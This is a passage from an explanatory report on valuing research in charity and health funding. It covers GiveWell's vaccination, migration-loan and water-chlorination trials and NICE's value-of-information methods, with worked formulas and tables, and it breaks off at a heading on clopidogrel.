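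The 10x estimate counted only future costs. That was the right comparison in 2019, because GiveWell could not recover what it had already spent, but an estimate for the whole trial, made at the start, would have been lower. GiveWell also forecast a 50% chance that New Incentives would become a top charity rated at 5x or more by November 2020, and a 5% chance that it would become one rated at 10x or more. New Incentives became a top charity that month, at about 11x.

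### How much a death should count

Part of the jump from 5x to 11x probably came from another study, a survey of the people GiveWell's programmes serve. It changed how many years of doubled consumption GiveWell counts as equal to preventing one death. One method in the survey estimated the value of a life from what people would pay for a small reduction in the risk of dying. The other, a choice experiment, estimated it from the options people picked. Brown gives the results in years of doubled consumption for one person.

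| Death averted | GiveWell's weight, 2019 | Survey, payment for lower risk | Survey, choices | GiveWell's weight, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child under five | 47 | 143 | 318 | 100 |
| Person aged five or over | 85 | 118 | 167 | 100 |

GiveWell had valued an older person's life at nearly twice a young child's, but the people surveyed gave the child priority. GiveWell moved to equal weights, which were lower than all four of the survey's figures. The two methods differ by more than a factor of two for young children, and a larger survey would not necessarily close the gap, because the methods use different questions. GiveWell has not settled on a single weight since. It now counts a life as about 50 doublings when it assesses programmes that aim to raise incomes.

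The change in weights moved some estimates more than a trial usually would. A programme rated 5x rose to about 10.6x if all of its benefit came from preventing young children's deaths, although nobody had learned anything new about the programme. About two-thirds of New Incentives' estimated benefit came from preventing such deaths, so its 11x rating would have been about 7x with the 2019 weight for a child. GiveWell had estimated a 22.5% chance of a top charity rated at 7.5x or more, so a rating of 7x would have been only mildly surprising.

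### What the vaccination grants achieved

GiveWell directed over $120 million to New Incentives for the years 2020 to 2026. It then agreed to give a further $19 million to continue the programme in nine states until March 2028, according to GiveWell's *New Incentives — Extension of Support in Northern Nigeria (March 2025)*. Its cost-effectiveness estimates for those states range from 11x to 44x.

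GiveWell expected the first large grant, $16.8 million for 2021 to 2023, to enrol about 440,000 children at $38 each. It now estimates that the completed grant enrolled about 910,000 at $18 each, because the programme grew, New Incentives cut costs and the naira lost value. GiveWell also now puts an unvaccinated child's risk of dying from a preventable disease at 6.1%, up from 4.4%. It rates the grant at about 25x and expects it to avert about 7,900 deaths instead of 4,300. An earlier version of this review contained errors, which GiveWell found after an outside critic questioned its figures.

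The trial showed that the payments increased vaccination, but it did not measure most of what raised the rating from 11x to 25x, including savings that came later. The gain credited to the trial therefore depends on which rating is used. If the $120 million would otherwise have gone to programmes at 10x, moving it to one at 11x was worth as much as another $12 million of grants at 10x, three times the cost of the trial. At 25x, moving it was worth $180 million. A funder considering the trial in advance would have had to multiply either figure by the chance of a good result. At a 30% chance, the lower figure becomes $3.6 million, slightly less than the trial cost. These sums ignore discounting and the separate grants that kept the programme running during the trial.

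### Lending people the bus fare

In rural northern Bangladesh, work is scarce and food is expensive in the weeks before the main harvest. Many landless families send someone to work elsewhere in the country for two or three months, but others cannot afford to. No Lean Season, a programme of the charity Evidence Action, offered them interest-free loans of about $12, enough for a bus fare and a few nights' lodging.

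The early evidence was strong. In trials in 2008 and 2014, offering the loan raised the share of households sending a migrant from about 35% by 22 to 25 percentage points. In 2014, the effect reached 40 points in villages where the lender offered loans to 70% of eligible households. Those who migrated because of the loan earned nearly 50% more over the following months. A trial in 2013 found no increase in migration, perhaps because of political violence that year. GiveWell made No Lean Season a top charity in November 2017 and rated it about five times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

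By then a much larger trial had begun, and GiveWell contributed $250,000 to it. A local microfinance organisation ran the programme. The researchers randomly chose 40 of its 110 branches to offer loans to about 158,000 eligible households in 2017, roughly ten times as many as the year before. They left some villages around each of these branches without loans, including one in the middle of the lending area, to see whether the extra migrants were taking jobs from other people.

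Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2018), in *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results*, found that migration was 1 percentage point higher in villages with loans than in villages far from any that had them, with a standard error of 3.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +8, which excludes even the smallest effect from the successful early trials. They also found no detectable effect on food or income.

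The researchers repeated the trial in 2018 with some changes to the programme. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) puts the effect in the two districts where the early trials had taken place at 4 points in 2017 and 12 points in 2018. In the neighbouring districts added later, the 2018 effect was zero, although the households there looked much the same.

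Mitchell and colleagues blame the way loan officers chose whom to pursue. The lender judged officers by the number of loans they made. Officers could usually tell which families already planned to migrate, and lending to those families was a safe way to raise the total. But a loan changes little for a family that would have gone anyway. In 2018 just over half of eligible households remembered being offered a loan, and households with a history of migration were more likely to remember an offer. Among households willing to take a loan, Mitchell and colleagues estimate that officers put nearly twice as much effort into those who would have migrated regardless as into those who needed the money to go.

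The lender's records showed that about 41% of eligible households took a loan and migrated in 2018, the same share as in the successful 2008 trial. Ordinary monitoring could not have revealed that most of those people would have left anyway, which became clear only from a comparison with villages without loans.

GiveWell had expected the programme to achieve 80% of the effect in the high-intensity villages of 2014, or about 32 points. After the 2017 result it lowered this to 40%, or 16 points, and its cost-effectiveness estimate fell from about 5x to about 2.5x, according to its *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*. It removed No Lean Season from its list of top charities. The 2018 result suggests that 16 points was still too high, since 12 points would imply about 2x, and less in the new districts.

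Brown says that without the trial GiveWell would probably have given the programme $5 million a year. If that money went to programmes at 5x instead, the gain each year would equal $2.5 million of grants at 5x, or ten times the $250,000 GiveWell contributed to the trial. Other funders also paid for part of the trial, so GiveWell can't claim the whole gain.

The gain may not have lasted long anyway. In February 2019 Evidence Action learned of allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe officials, and ended the partnership. Investigators could not confirm the bribe. Evidence Action's *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives two reasons for closing the programme: the 2017 trial, and the year or two it would take to rebuild with a new partner. Without the trial, Evidence Action might have rebuilt the programme, or the grants might still have stopped.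 The 2018 results came too late to affect the decision.

The same weakness could affect New Incentives, which grew from 98 clinics at the end of 2019 to 5,862 by the end of 2023. Mitchell and colleagues list conditional payments among the kinds of programme at risk. New Incentives pays eligible parents who bring a child for vaccination, so its staff have less scope to choose participants than the loan officers did. But GiveWell estimates that 76% of the children reached would have been vaccinated without the payments, so the programme changes the outcome for only 24 in every 100. If the true share were 82%, the first grant's estimated cost-effectiveness would fall from 25x to about 19x, and it would fall to 6x if the share were about 94%. A much smaller error would bring a state rated at 11x down to 6x.

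GiveWell cannot yet check these shares well, because New Incentives surveys vaccination rates before and after it enters an area but does not survey areas without the programme. Rates in northern Nigeria were already rising, so a rise after New Incentives arrives does not show what the payments achieved.

### The information grants of 2025

GiveWell made 18 information grants in 2025, totaling $39 million, and most are too recent to judge. GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* discusses three projects, which differ in what GiveWell can learn from them and how soon.

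The largest question is whether some version of cash transfers, now rated at 3x to 4x, can reach the 6x threshold. In November 2025 GiveWell gave GiveDirectly about $4.6 million to try three variations. The table shows GiveWell's estimates of the good each pilot does directly and of the chance that GiveWell will fund the variation afterwards if the pilot does not fail.

| Pilot | Budget | Direct value | How GiveWell will learn | Chance of later funding |
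|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi: $500 or $1,000 to about 1,850 businesses before households receive cash | $1.9 million | 6x | Randomised trial with 6,400 businesses | 60% |
| Mozambique: $550 each to about 2,000 people, chiefly adults aged 18 to 35, in a very poor district | $1.5 million | 5x | Surveys before and after, no control group | 40% |
| Uganda: $644 each to about 1,216 households near new footbridges | $1.2 million | 4x | Surveys before and after, set against older data on bridges without cash | 25% |

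The Malawi pilot follows from the Kenyan finding that cash brings gains to neighbours. If shops and mills can expand before the money arrives, they may meet the new demand without raising prices. GiveWell values the option to expand the successful pilots at 12x, after taking off a third because GiveDirectly might have found the money elsewhere. This value is roughly proportional to the chances in the last column, so halving all of them would reduce it to about 6x. GiveWell warns that the designs in Mozambique and Uganda may not be convincing enough to justify large grants even if the results look good. Results from those two should come by 2027, and from Malawi by 2029.

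The second project tests home delivery of oral rehydration salts. The salts are a cheap and effective treatment for dehydration from diarrhoea, but many children who need them never get them. GiveWell funded a large randomised trial with the Clinton Health Access Initiative in the Nigerian state of Bauchi. First results show that about 3,000 local distributors reached around 80% of households with young children, and that use of the salts increased. GiveWell is considering whether to fund the approach on a larger scale.

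The third project, in India, was a survey, not a trial. Fortify Health tries to reduce anaemia by working with millers to add iron to wheat flour. GiveWell was unsure how much of this flour people eat and who in the household eats it, so it paid for a survey of households in six cities. The answers reduced the uncertainty in its estimate, and GiveWell used them when it decided to renew the programme's funding. Such a survey cannot show whether iron in flour prevents anaemia, but it can correct inputs that the whole estimate depends on, without waiting for anybody's health to change.

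### How far to trust the method

Brown's examples are all studies that changed GiveWell's decisions, and GiveWell's account of 2025 covers three projects among 18 grants. To judge whether the research is worth its cost, a donor would also need to know about the studies that changed nothing, and how often GiveWell had expected them to succeed. GiveWell's yearly spending on new trials would pay for about five like the one in Brown's example, so it would take about 15 years to fund the roughly 75 trials needed to tell a true success rate of 30% from one of 20%. Even then, the success rate alone would not show whether the research was worth its cost, because one very large success could justify many failures.

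GiveWell's smaller forecasts give some idea of how accurate its guesses are. It made 21 forecasts about its New Incentives grants, on matters such as vaccine shortages and the pace of expansion, and counts eight as accurate. About 14 should have been accurate if the stated probabilities were right, although several forecasts overlap. GiveWell expected larger grants and fewer shortages than there were, but it underestimated how well the programme would keep up its quality as it grew, so lowering every guess would not correct the errors.

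The optimizer's curse also applies to research grants if GiveWell picks the studies with the highest calculated multiples. If a study's calculated multiple is 12x and the alternative's is 10x, a small overestimate could erase the difference.

The $2 million for the study could also help people now. If a 10x programme averts a death for every $4,000, which is within GiveWell's range for its top charities, the money would avert 500 deaths this year. Spending it on the study would do as much good as averting about 610 deaths if the chance of a favourable result is 30%, or about 405 if it is 20%. The 610 is an average, and there is a 70% chance that the study would avert none. A donor who discounts the future at 10% a year instead of 4% would rate the study at about 9x and fund the programme.

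The choice between research and direct giving is less stark when the study itself delivers the programme. New Incentives had enrolled 194,000 infants by December 2019, while the trial was still running, and GiveWell's estimate that finishing the trial was worth 10x left out any direct benefit to them. In the three cash pilots, between 65% and 78% of the budget goes to recipients. GiveWell's estimates of the pilots' direct value average about 5x, so compared with spending the same $4.6 million at 6x, the learning costs the equivalent of about $650,000 in grants.

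## Water chlorination: an uncertain effect on child deaths

The vaccination and migration trials measured their main outcomes within a few years. The main benefit of chlorinating drinking water is fewer deaths among young children, but no single trial has been large enough to measure that well. Contaminated water causes diarrhoea, and chlorine kills most of the bacteria and viruses responsible. In January 2022 GiveWell agreed to give Evidence Action up to $65 million for chlorine dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. A dispenser is a tank beside a well or pump, with a valve that people turn to put a dose of chlorine into their container before filling it with water. GiveWell rated the grant at 7x, which depended on how many deaths chlorine prevents and how many people use the dispensers.

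### More deaths prevented than diarrhoea causes

Trials of water treatment usually ask parents whether their children have had diarrhoea. For *Water Treatment And Child Mortality* (2023), Kremer, Luby and colleagues found 52 randomised trials and asked the researchers who ran them whether they had also recorded deaths. The first version of the paper pooled 15 trials, in which 509 of 25,300 children died. The current version pools 18 trials and estimates that water treatment reduces the odds of dying before the age of five by 24% (95% confidence interval 7% to 37%). Because deaths were rare, the reduction in risk is almost the same.

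A 24% fall in child deaths is hard to explain. Intestinal infections cause about 14.5% of deaths among young children in the poorest countries, according to IHME's estimates, so preventing all of them would not be enough. Chlorination prevents about 23% of diarrhoea cases. If it prevents the same share of diarrhoea deaths, total deaths should fall by 23% of 14.5%, or 3.3%.

Part of the gap may arise because IHME assigns only one cause to each death, and a child weakened by repeated diarrhoea may die of pneumonia. GiveWell's *Water Quality Interventions* (2022) reviews non-randomised studies of cities, mostly American and European, that cleaned up their water in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The median fall in deaths among young children was about 12%, and seven of eight studies suggest that clean water also reduced deaths from other diseases, mainly respiratory ones.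 The modern trials give less support to the idea that diarrhoea kills indirectly through malnutrition. Five of the six that measured children's growth found no improvement, although four of those five also found no effect on diarrhoea, possibly because households barely used the treatment.

The pooled estimate may also be too high. Researchers who saw fewer deaths among treated children may have been more likely to keep the data. Kremer and colleagues found no clear sign of this, but correcting for it anyway reduced their first estimate from 28% to 17%. Many trials also gave families soap, filters or covered storage containers, so the effect can't all be attributed to chlorine. Later trials tended to find smaller effects, perhaps because more children now receive rotavirus vaccines and rehydration salts, though Kremer and colleagues note that this trend could be due to chance. A separate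 analysis, *Impact on childhood mortality of interventions to improve drinking water*, covers about 2,600 deaths and finds a 17% fall, but it includes sanitation and handwashing programmes, and 11 of its 35 studies were not randomised.

### GiveWell's lower figure

GiveWell, which helped to pay for the work by Kremer and colleagues, did its own pooling of the five trials that lasted at least a year and used chlorine without filters or similar treatments. It estimated a 14% fall in deaths, with a 95% interval from a 32% fall to a 10% rise. GiveWell's *Chlorine Vouchers* gives a later, revised estimate of a 12% fall, with an interval from a 31% fall to a 13% rise. GiveWell reduces this by a quarter, to 9%, because some trials included other help. It then adjusts for how many people use the chlorine and how common intestinal infections are in each place.

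GiveWell also sets an upper limit on the effect by assuming that deaths from all infections and malnutrition can fall by no more than the same percentage as diarrhoea. In Kenya, it expects devices that chlorinate water automatically to reduce diarrhoea by 17%, which limits the fall in all child deaths to 11%. Its 2022 estimates for programmes ran from 6% to 11%. Three researchers it consulted found that range plausible, though one thought 11% was close to the highest believable value.

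Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present criticised this approach in the essay that shared first prize with Noah Haber's. They objected, among other things, to GiveWell's decision to leave out a Kenyan trial. *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues, 2021) reported that four years of free chlorine in that trial cut child deaths by 63%. GiveWell considers even the low end of the trial's confidence interval implausible. Romer and Romer Present wanted to include the trial and replace the upper limit with a formal prior, like the one GiveWell uses for deworming.

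A limit and a prior treat surprising evidence differently. For the Kenyan dispensers, the trials implied a 6.1% fall in child deaths, but GiveWell used its limit of 5.6%, according to *GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023). It would also have used 5.6% if the trials had implied a 20% fall, whereas with a prior, its estimate would have been higher for 20% than for 6.1%.

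The result then depends on the prior, as it did for deworming. GiveWell's 12% estimate has a standard error of about 11 points. If a donor starts from the 3.3% that diarrhoea alone would explain, the shrinkage formula gives about 4% when the prior's standard deviation is 3 points and about 7% when it is 10 points. A donor who starts from the 12% fall in the historical studies has no reason to shrink the estimate.

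GiveWell kept the Kenyan trial out and said it would consider the Bayesian method. It expected the whole critique, which also covered costs, discounting and the ages of the children saved, to change its estimate for dispensers by roughly 5% to 10%.

In a September 2025 review of the grant, GiveWell estimated that the dispensers had cut child deaths by 6%, with a 25th-to-75th percentile range of 3% to 10%. Across that range, the grant's multiple moves only from 4x to 6x, because deaths account for about half of the estimated benefit. The rest is mostly lower medical bills and higher incomes later in life, which GiveWell estimates separately and with little direct evidence. The threshold was then 10x, so learning the true effect on deaths would probably not have changed the decision about these dispensers. It could still change decisions in places with higher death rates, where estimates are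 closer to the threshold.

### How large a trial would have to be

The number of children a trial needs depends on how often the outcome happens and how much the treatment changes it. For two equal groups, the standard formula is:

children per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the chance of the outcome without treatment and p₂ is the chance with it. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none.

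In a trial in Malawi, 16.4% of children in the comparison group had had diarrhoea in the past month, versus 11.9% of children whose families received vouchers for free chlorine. By the formula, a trial needs only about 940 children per group to detect that difference.

Deaths are much rarer. In the poorest countries, about 1.6% of children under five die each year. If chlorine reduces that by 8%, to 1.47%, the difference is only 0.13 percentage points, so the formula gives about 145,000 children per group. The table shows the total for both groups if researchers follow each child for one year.

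| Fall in child deaths | Source of the figure | Children needed | Deaths expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | Kremer and colleagues' pooled estimate | 30,000 | 420 |
| 12% | GiveWell's pooled estimate | 126,000 | 1,900 |
| 8% | GiveWell's estimate for vouchers | 290,000 | 4,500 |
| 6% | GiveWell's estimate for dispensers | 520,000 | 8,100 |
| 3.3% | Deaths from diarrhoea alone | 1.7 million | 27,000 |

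The number of children a trial needs depends heavily on how many extra families drink chlorinated water. If only half as many do so as the researchers planned for, the effect on deaths halves, and the trial needs roughly four times as many children to detect it.

Following each child for two years would roughly halve the number of children needed. Treating whole villages, as most programmes do, raises it because children in the same village share risks and so provide less independent evidence. With 50 young children per village and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the number needed to detect an 8% effect rises by about half, to 430,000.

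Even that trial would leave much of the dispute open. If it found a fall of 8%, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 13%. The interval would exclude zero, which few people believe is the true effect anyway, but it would include both the 3.3% and the 12%.

### What GiveWell thought the trial was worth

GiveWell still wanted a large trial, and estimated its value with the same method it uses for other research grants. The trial would have tested vouchers, but GiveWell counted all the money the result could redirect across dispensers, vouchers and automatic devices. It assumed it would otherwise spend $46 million a year on chlorination for ten years, and that any money moved elsewhere would fund programmes at 10x.

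After a bad result, GiveWell would move $14 million a year from chlorination at 8x to other programmes at 10x. After a good result, it would move $39 million a year from other programmes at 10x to chlorination at 12x. Each dollar moved gains 2x, so a bad result is worth $28 million a year at the benchmark's value and a good one $78 million. A result that confirmed the existing estimate would be worth nothing. With a 33% chance each of a good and a bad result, a 5% discount rate and a cost of $25 million, the trial's multiple is:

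0.33 × ($28 million + $78 million) × 7.7 / $25 million ≈ 11

The 7.7 is the discounted equivalent of ten years. Another version of the calculation, which assumed a $10 million trial and a 15% chance each of a good and a bad result, gave 12x. With those chances, the $25 million trial would have come out at only about 5x. The chances used in both versions are guesses.

The calculation also assumes that the ten years of gains begin almost immediately. GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab at the University of Chicago — Bridge Grant*, from January 2024, forecasts how the trial would change GiveWell's estimate by the end of 2028. Delaying the gains by five years would lower the result from 11x to about 8.5x, less than the 10x the money could achieve elsewhere.

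GiveWell raised the 11x to 18x, mainly because the trial might persuade other funders to pay for cleaner water. It assumed a 5% chance that the trial would redirect 5% of $140 billion in spending on access to water, an expected $350 million. But the World Bank passage it quotes gives $140 billion as aid for all purposes in 2014. Aid for water is a small part of that, so the true figure would be far lower. With the smaller adjustment for other funders that GiveWell used for the $10 million trial, the result is 11x again.

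About three-quarters of the calculated value comes from a good result. But where the upper limit already applies, as for the Kenyan dispensers, a better trial result cannot raise GiveWell's estimate unless GiveWell drops the limit. It probably would, because it adopted the limit to guard against an imprecise estimate.

### A cheaper question with a clearer answer

While GiveWell was planning the trial, it learned that it had overestimated how many people used the dispensers. It had funded the Kenya Study of Water Treatment and Child Survival, which follows up an earlier trial to measure child deaths. In late 2023 the study's researchers noticed much less chlorine in people's water than Evidence Action had reported from the same area. Evidence Action then ran its own comparison in about 70 Kenyan villages and found at least 40% fewer users than it had estimated from its routine checks.

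Independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi, which cost GiveWell a little over $900,000, found fewer than 2 million users instead of 5 million. Erin Crossett, who leads GiveWell's water team, attributes the gap to several small biases. Evidence Action's staff tested the water by comparing its shade of pink with a colour wheel, and faint shades are easy to misread. When Evidence Action began requiring photographs of the tests, the reported rate fell by 20 percentage points. Staff also seem to have interviewed households that were more likely than average to use the dispensers.

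GiveWell estimated that renewing the grant in those two countries would be worth about 2x, below its threshold of 8x at the time, and decided not to renew it. It might have declined anyway, since its estimate for the original grant had already fallen to 5x. But Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, says it was a mistake not to pay for such checks earlier, given how little they cost compared with a $65 million grant.

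The surveys also reduced the value of the mortality trial. In its calculation, GiveWell had given dispensers half the weight in its estimate for chlorination, at an average of 10.8x. If deaths are half the benefit of a programme at 2x, then to reach today's threshold of 6x, chlorine would have to prevent about five times as many deaths as GiveWell thinks it does.

### The trial that has not started

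GiveWell gave the Development Innovation Lab, a research group at the University of Chicago, $1.8 million in January 2023 and $896,000 a year later to prepare the trial. GiveWell estimated a 60% chance that it would fund the full trial by September 2024, but it received no proposal, mainly because too few extra families used chlorine in the places the researchers tested.

GiveWell's *University of California, Berkeley — In-Line Chlorination Research* describes another attempt, which GiveWell funded with $2.1 million in May 2025. The Berkeley team is testing in-line chlorinators, which add chlorine as water flows through a pipe, so people don't have to remember to add it. Of 40 communities in the Nigerian states of Kano and Cross River, 20 receive the devices. The researchers are measuring how much chlorine reaches people's homes across the seasons, and whether people accept the taste. In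 an earlier Indian pilot, residents believed that chlorinated water stopped a popular rice dish from fermenting. A draft proposal for the mortality trial is due by January 2027 and a final one that May. GiveWell again puts the chance that it will fund the trial at 60%.

GiveWell has funded many small pilots at once. Its *Safe Water Projects* lists 13 grants worth about $16 million for in-line chlorination in six African countries, and five later grants brought the total to 18. Independent firms are surveying chlorine use and contamination before and after each pilot, with results due in 2027. The pilots will not measure deaths, but GiveWell estimates that the first 13 will prevent more than 2,000. If the pilots work, GiveWell sees more than $100 million in further grants it could make in the same countries. It is also looking for alternatives to chlorine, such as filters and ultraviolet light,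 partly because of the surveys in Uganda and Malawi, according to *How We're Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026).

### Withholding chlorine

GiveWell is fairly confident that chlorine prevents some child deaths and is unsure only how many. Researchers often justify a comparison group by saying that nobody knows whether the treatment works, but that argument is weak here. If chlorine reduces child deaths by 8%, then in a trial with 145,000 children in each group, about 185 more children would die in the group without chlorine.

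GiveWell acknowledges the problem in its grant to Berkeley for a trial in which the comparison communities go without chlorination for 12 to 18 months. Its main defence is that nobody was about to install the devices there on a large scale, so the trial does not deprive those communities of anything. The defence would fail if a funder could afford to treat the comparison villages and had somebody to do it, because the trial would then be the reason their children went without chlorination.

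When a programme can't reach everybody at once, expanding it while studying it can avoid the conflict. The organisers can draw lots to decide which villages go first, much as the Kenyan deworming schools started in different years. Evidence Action installed about 24,000 new dispensers in Uganda and Malawi over two years, and by its own figures roughly half a million young children lived near them. That is close to the 520,000 that a trial needs to detect a 6% fall in deaths, before allowing for randomising by village instead of by child. Random ordering would have cost little and delayed few people. But with a third of the expected users, the effect on deaths would have been nearer 2%, and the trial would almost certainly not have detected it.

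With a random order, researchers can also compare villages only until the last ones get chlorine, and making those villages wait longer brings back the original objection. Giving the comparison villages a less effective form of chlorination would be kinder, but it would shrink the difference between the groups, so the trial would need many more children. Another option is to measure something more common than death. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, GiveWell is funding a randomised trial alongside a programme that tracks young children's hospital admissions for diarrhoea. Such a trial can be smaller, but it cannot show whether chlorine prevents deaths from other diseases, which is the main disagreement.

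The trial's cost matters more than the comparison group. If GiveWell spent the $25 million on its top charities, it would avert about 6,250 deaths at $4,000 each.

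## Medical treatments in Britain: deciding and researching as separate choices

GiveWell has to weigh each proposed trial against the deaths that the same money could avert now. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) faces a similar choice whenever a promising treatment has little evidence behind it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the NHS must pay for, and it can also ask for more research. Health economists at the University of York gave NICE a method that treats these as two decisions, and later worked out how one can interfere with the other.

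### Net benefit

Health economists usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as less. To compare a new treatment with an old one, they commonly divide the extra cost by the extra QALYs. NICE has typically accepted ratios up to about £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

This ratio is hard to interpret when the results are uncertain. In *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress*, Siverskog, Andersson and colleagues (2025) estimated that people who used a free phone app gained 0.0065 QALYs over nine months and cost Swedish public health care SEK 46,359 (about $4,400) less than they would have without it. The ratio is about minus SEK 7 million per QALY. A treatment that cost SEK 46,359 more and lost 0.0065 QALYs would have the same ratio, despite being worse on both counts. The 95%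 interval for the QALY gain ran from −0.0219 to 0.0349, which includes zero. An ordinary confidence interval cannot describe the ratio in this case, because its magnitude grows without limit as the gain approaches zero and its sign changes when the gain becomes a loss.

Economists can avoid this problem by expressing the same results as a net benefit:

net benefit = (value of a QALY × QALYs gained) − extra cost

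The value of a QALY should be what it costs the health service to produce one elsewhere. A positive net benefit then means that the treatment adds more health than the same money would add in other care. At SEK 500,000 per QALY, the app's net benefit is about SEK 49,600 per user. Dividing by the value of a QALY gives the same result in QALYs. Net benefit has an ordinary average and interval, and an analyst can use it to rank any number of treatments.

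### Why significance is irrelevant to adoption

Siverskog and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between using the app and not using it (p = 0.46). They also estimated a 92% chance that the app is cost-effective, mainly because it seems to save money and costs only about SEK 12 per user. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) argued that a health service should ignore the significance test when deciding whether to adopt a treatment.

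Patients need treatment even while the evidence is uncertain. If a health service refuses a new treatment until the evidence is statistically significant, it is choosing the old one in the meantime. A significance test at the 5% level guards much more strictly against adopting a worse treatment than against rejecting a better one. Patients lose health from either mistake, and there is no reason to treat one loss as more serious because the old treatment came first. A service that wants the most health from its budget should therefore adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit.

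Suppose a new treatment has a mean net benefit of £500 per patient compared with the old one. The standard deviation is £2,000, which measures uncertainty about the average, not differences between patients. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is a 40% chance that the old treatment is better, so the result is far from statistically significant. If 10,000 patients will need treatment, a service that keeps the old one gives up £5 million of net benefit on average. The lower-bound rule that a critic proposed to GiveWell would lead to the same mistake.

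Uncertainty matters when the service decides whether to pay for more evidence. With a bell curve, the value of perfect information has an exact formula:

value per patient = s × [φ(d) − d × (1 − Φ(d))], where d = |m| / s

Here m is the mean net benefit and s is its standard deviation. φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d, and 1 − Φ(d) is the area under the curve beyond d. The formula gives the average loss from adopting the treatment that looks better now, counting the loss as zero whenever that treatment really is better. In the example, d is 0.25, φ(d) is 0.3867 and the area is 0.4013, so the value is:

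2,000 × (0.3867 − 0.25 × 0.4013) ≈ £573 per patient

For 10,000 patients, that is £5.7 million. A study that costs more than this cannot be worth funding, whatever it finds.

A significant result does not settle whether to do more research either. If the mean were £5,000 with the same standard deviation, the result would be clearly significant, and perfect information would be worth only about £4 per patient. Across a million patients, that would still be £4 million, enough to pay for a modest study.

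For the Swedish app, Siverskog and colleagues put the value of perfect information at SEK 5.4 million (about $510,000), assuming 988 users a year for five years. The formula gives roughly the same figure from their means and intervals. They conclude that Sweden can use the app without further research, but that other countries need stronger evidence. They accept the trial's results as reported, though the trial had only 179 participants, 6% of them men. The comparison group also received the app after three months, so the later results depend on the assumption that it worked equally well for both groups.

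### The best size for a study

A real trial removes only part of the uncertainty. The same formula gives the value of its results, with s replaced by s × √k. As in the discussion of deworming, k is the weight a sensible reader would give to the new evidence, s² / (s² + e²), where e is the trial's standard error. A larger trial has a smaller e, so k rises towards 1 and the value of the results towards that of perfect information.

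Larger trials also cost more. Suppose net benefit varies between patients with a standard deviation of £20,000, and a trial costs £500,000 plus £2,000 for each participant. Half of the participants get each treatment. The table shows what trials of different sizes are worth if 10,000 patients will be treated according to the result.

| Participants | Value of the results | Cost of the trial | Value minus cost |
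|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £1.6 million | £0.7 million | £0.9 million |
| 400 | £3.5 million | £1.3 million | £2.2 million |
| 600 | £4.0 million | £1.7 million | £2.3 million |
| 800 | £4.3 million | £2.1 million | £2.2 million |
| 1,600 | £4.9 million | £3.7 million | £1.2 million |
| 3,200 | £5.3 million | £6.9 million | −£1.6 million |

The best trial has about 600 participants. A trial planned in the usual way, to have an 80% chance of detecting a £500 difference, would need about 50,000, five times the number of patients who will ever need the treatment.

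The figures depend heavily on how many patients benefit from the result. If 5,000 of the 10,000 patients have already had treatment when the trial reports, the value of every trial in the table halves. The best trial then has about 350 participants, and its value exceeds its cost by less than £0.5 million. The effect is the same if everyone is still waiting but half of the doctors ignore the result.

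### Ranking many programmes on one budget

A health ministry may have to choose among dozens of programmes. *Cost-effectiveness analysis for sector-wide priority setting in health* (Hutubessy, 2003) explains how to build a stochastic league table, a method from World Health Organization analysts for comparing programmes whose uncertainty intervals overlap. A computer draws each programme's cost and health effect from their distributions, then finds the set of programmes that produces the most health within the budget. It repeats this 10,000 times and counts how often each programme appears in the best set. The analyst then does the same for other budgets.

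In Hutubessy's invented example, the ministry has a budget of 200 and can buy at most one version of each programme. The table shows two versions each of programmes B and C.

| Version | Mean cost | Mean health gain | Chance of being in the best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, smaller | 120 | 17 | slightly over 36% |
| B, larger | 150 | 20 | 36% |
| C, smaller | 50 | 22 | 36% |
| C, larger | 70 | 24.5 | 37% |

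Hutubessy argues that near-ties like these are useful to know about. For example, a ministry could pick the smaller version of C for fairness without losing much health.

But the probabilities do not show which versions belong together. The larger versions of B and C together cost 220 on average, which is over budget, but either one fits with the smaller version of the other. In *Determining the optimal combinations of mutually exclusive interventions*, an exchange of letters (Coyle, Baltussen and colleagues, 2003), Coyle objects that each programme's probability depends on decisions about the others, and that the method ignores the cost of the extra health. *Communicating uncertainty in economic evaluations* proposes extending the method to compare whole sets of programmes, including how they perform when results are worse than expected.

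An option's probability of being in the best set can also rise just because its estimates are more uncertain. When Hutubessy raised the standard deviation of one programme's cost from 20 to 70, its chance of being in the best set at a budget of 300 rose from 5% to 22%, although its mean cost and mean effect had not changed. The programme was now very cheap in some draws, but a ministry choosing today cannot know whether it will turn out cheap. Claxton's rule avoids this because it compares expected results and uses the spread only to judge what research would be worth.

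### What NICE adopted

The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* describes how the methods reached policy. The body that coordinated the NHS's research on treatments paid for a pilot in 2003 to see whether the value of information could help it set priorities. NICE paid for another in 2004 to support the research recommendations it makes alongside its decisions. NICE's 2008 methods guide required analysts to simulate the uncertainty in their models and recommended calculating the value of information. The 2013 guide kept both, and drew on York's work to explain when NICE should approve a treatment "only in research". York wrote this account as evidence of its own influence and may overstate its part, but the guides are public.

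The NHS can pay for a treatment only for patients in a suitable study (approval only in research), or for any eligible patient while the research goes on (approval with research). Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, set out when NICE should use each. If a treatment has a positive expected net benefit and approval would not hinder useful research, NICE can usually approve it with research. If approval would prevent the research, NICE has to weigh the health of patients who need the treatment now against the health of those who would gain from better evidence later.

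### Clopidogrel

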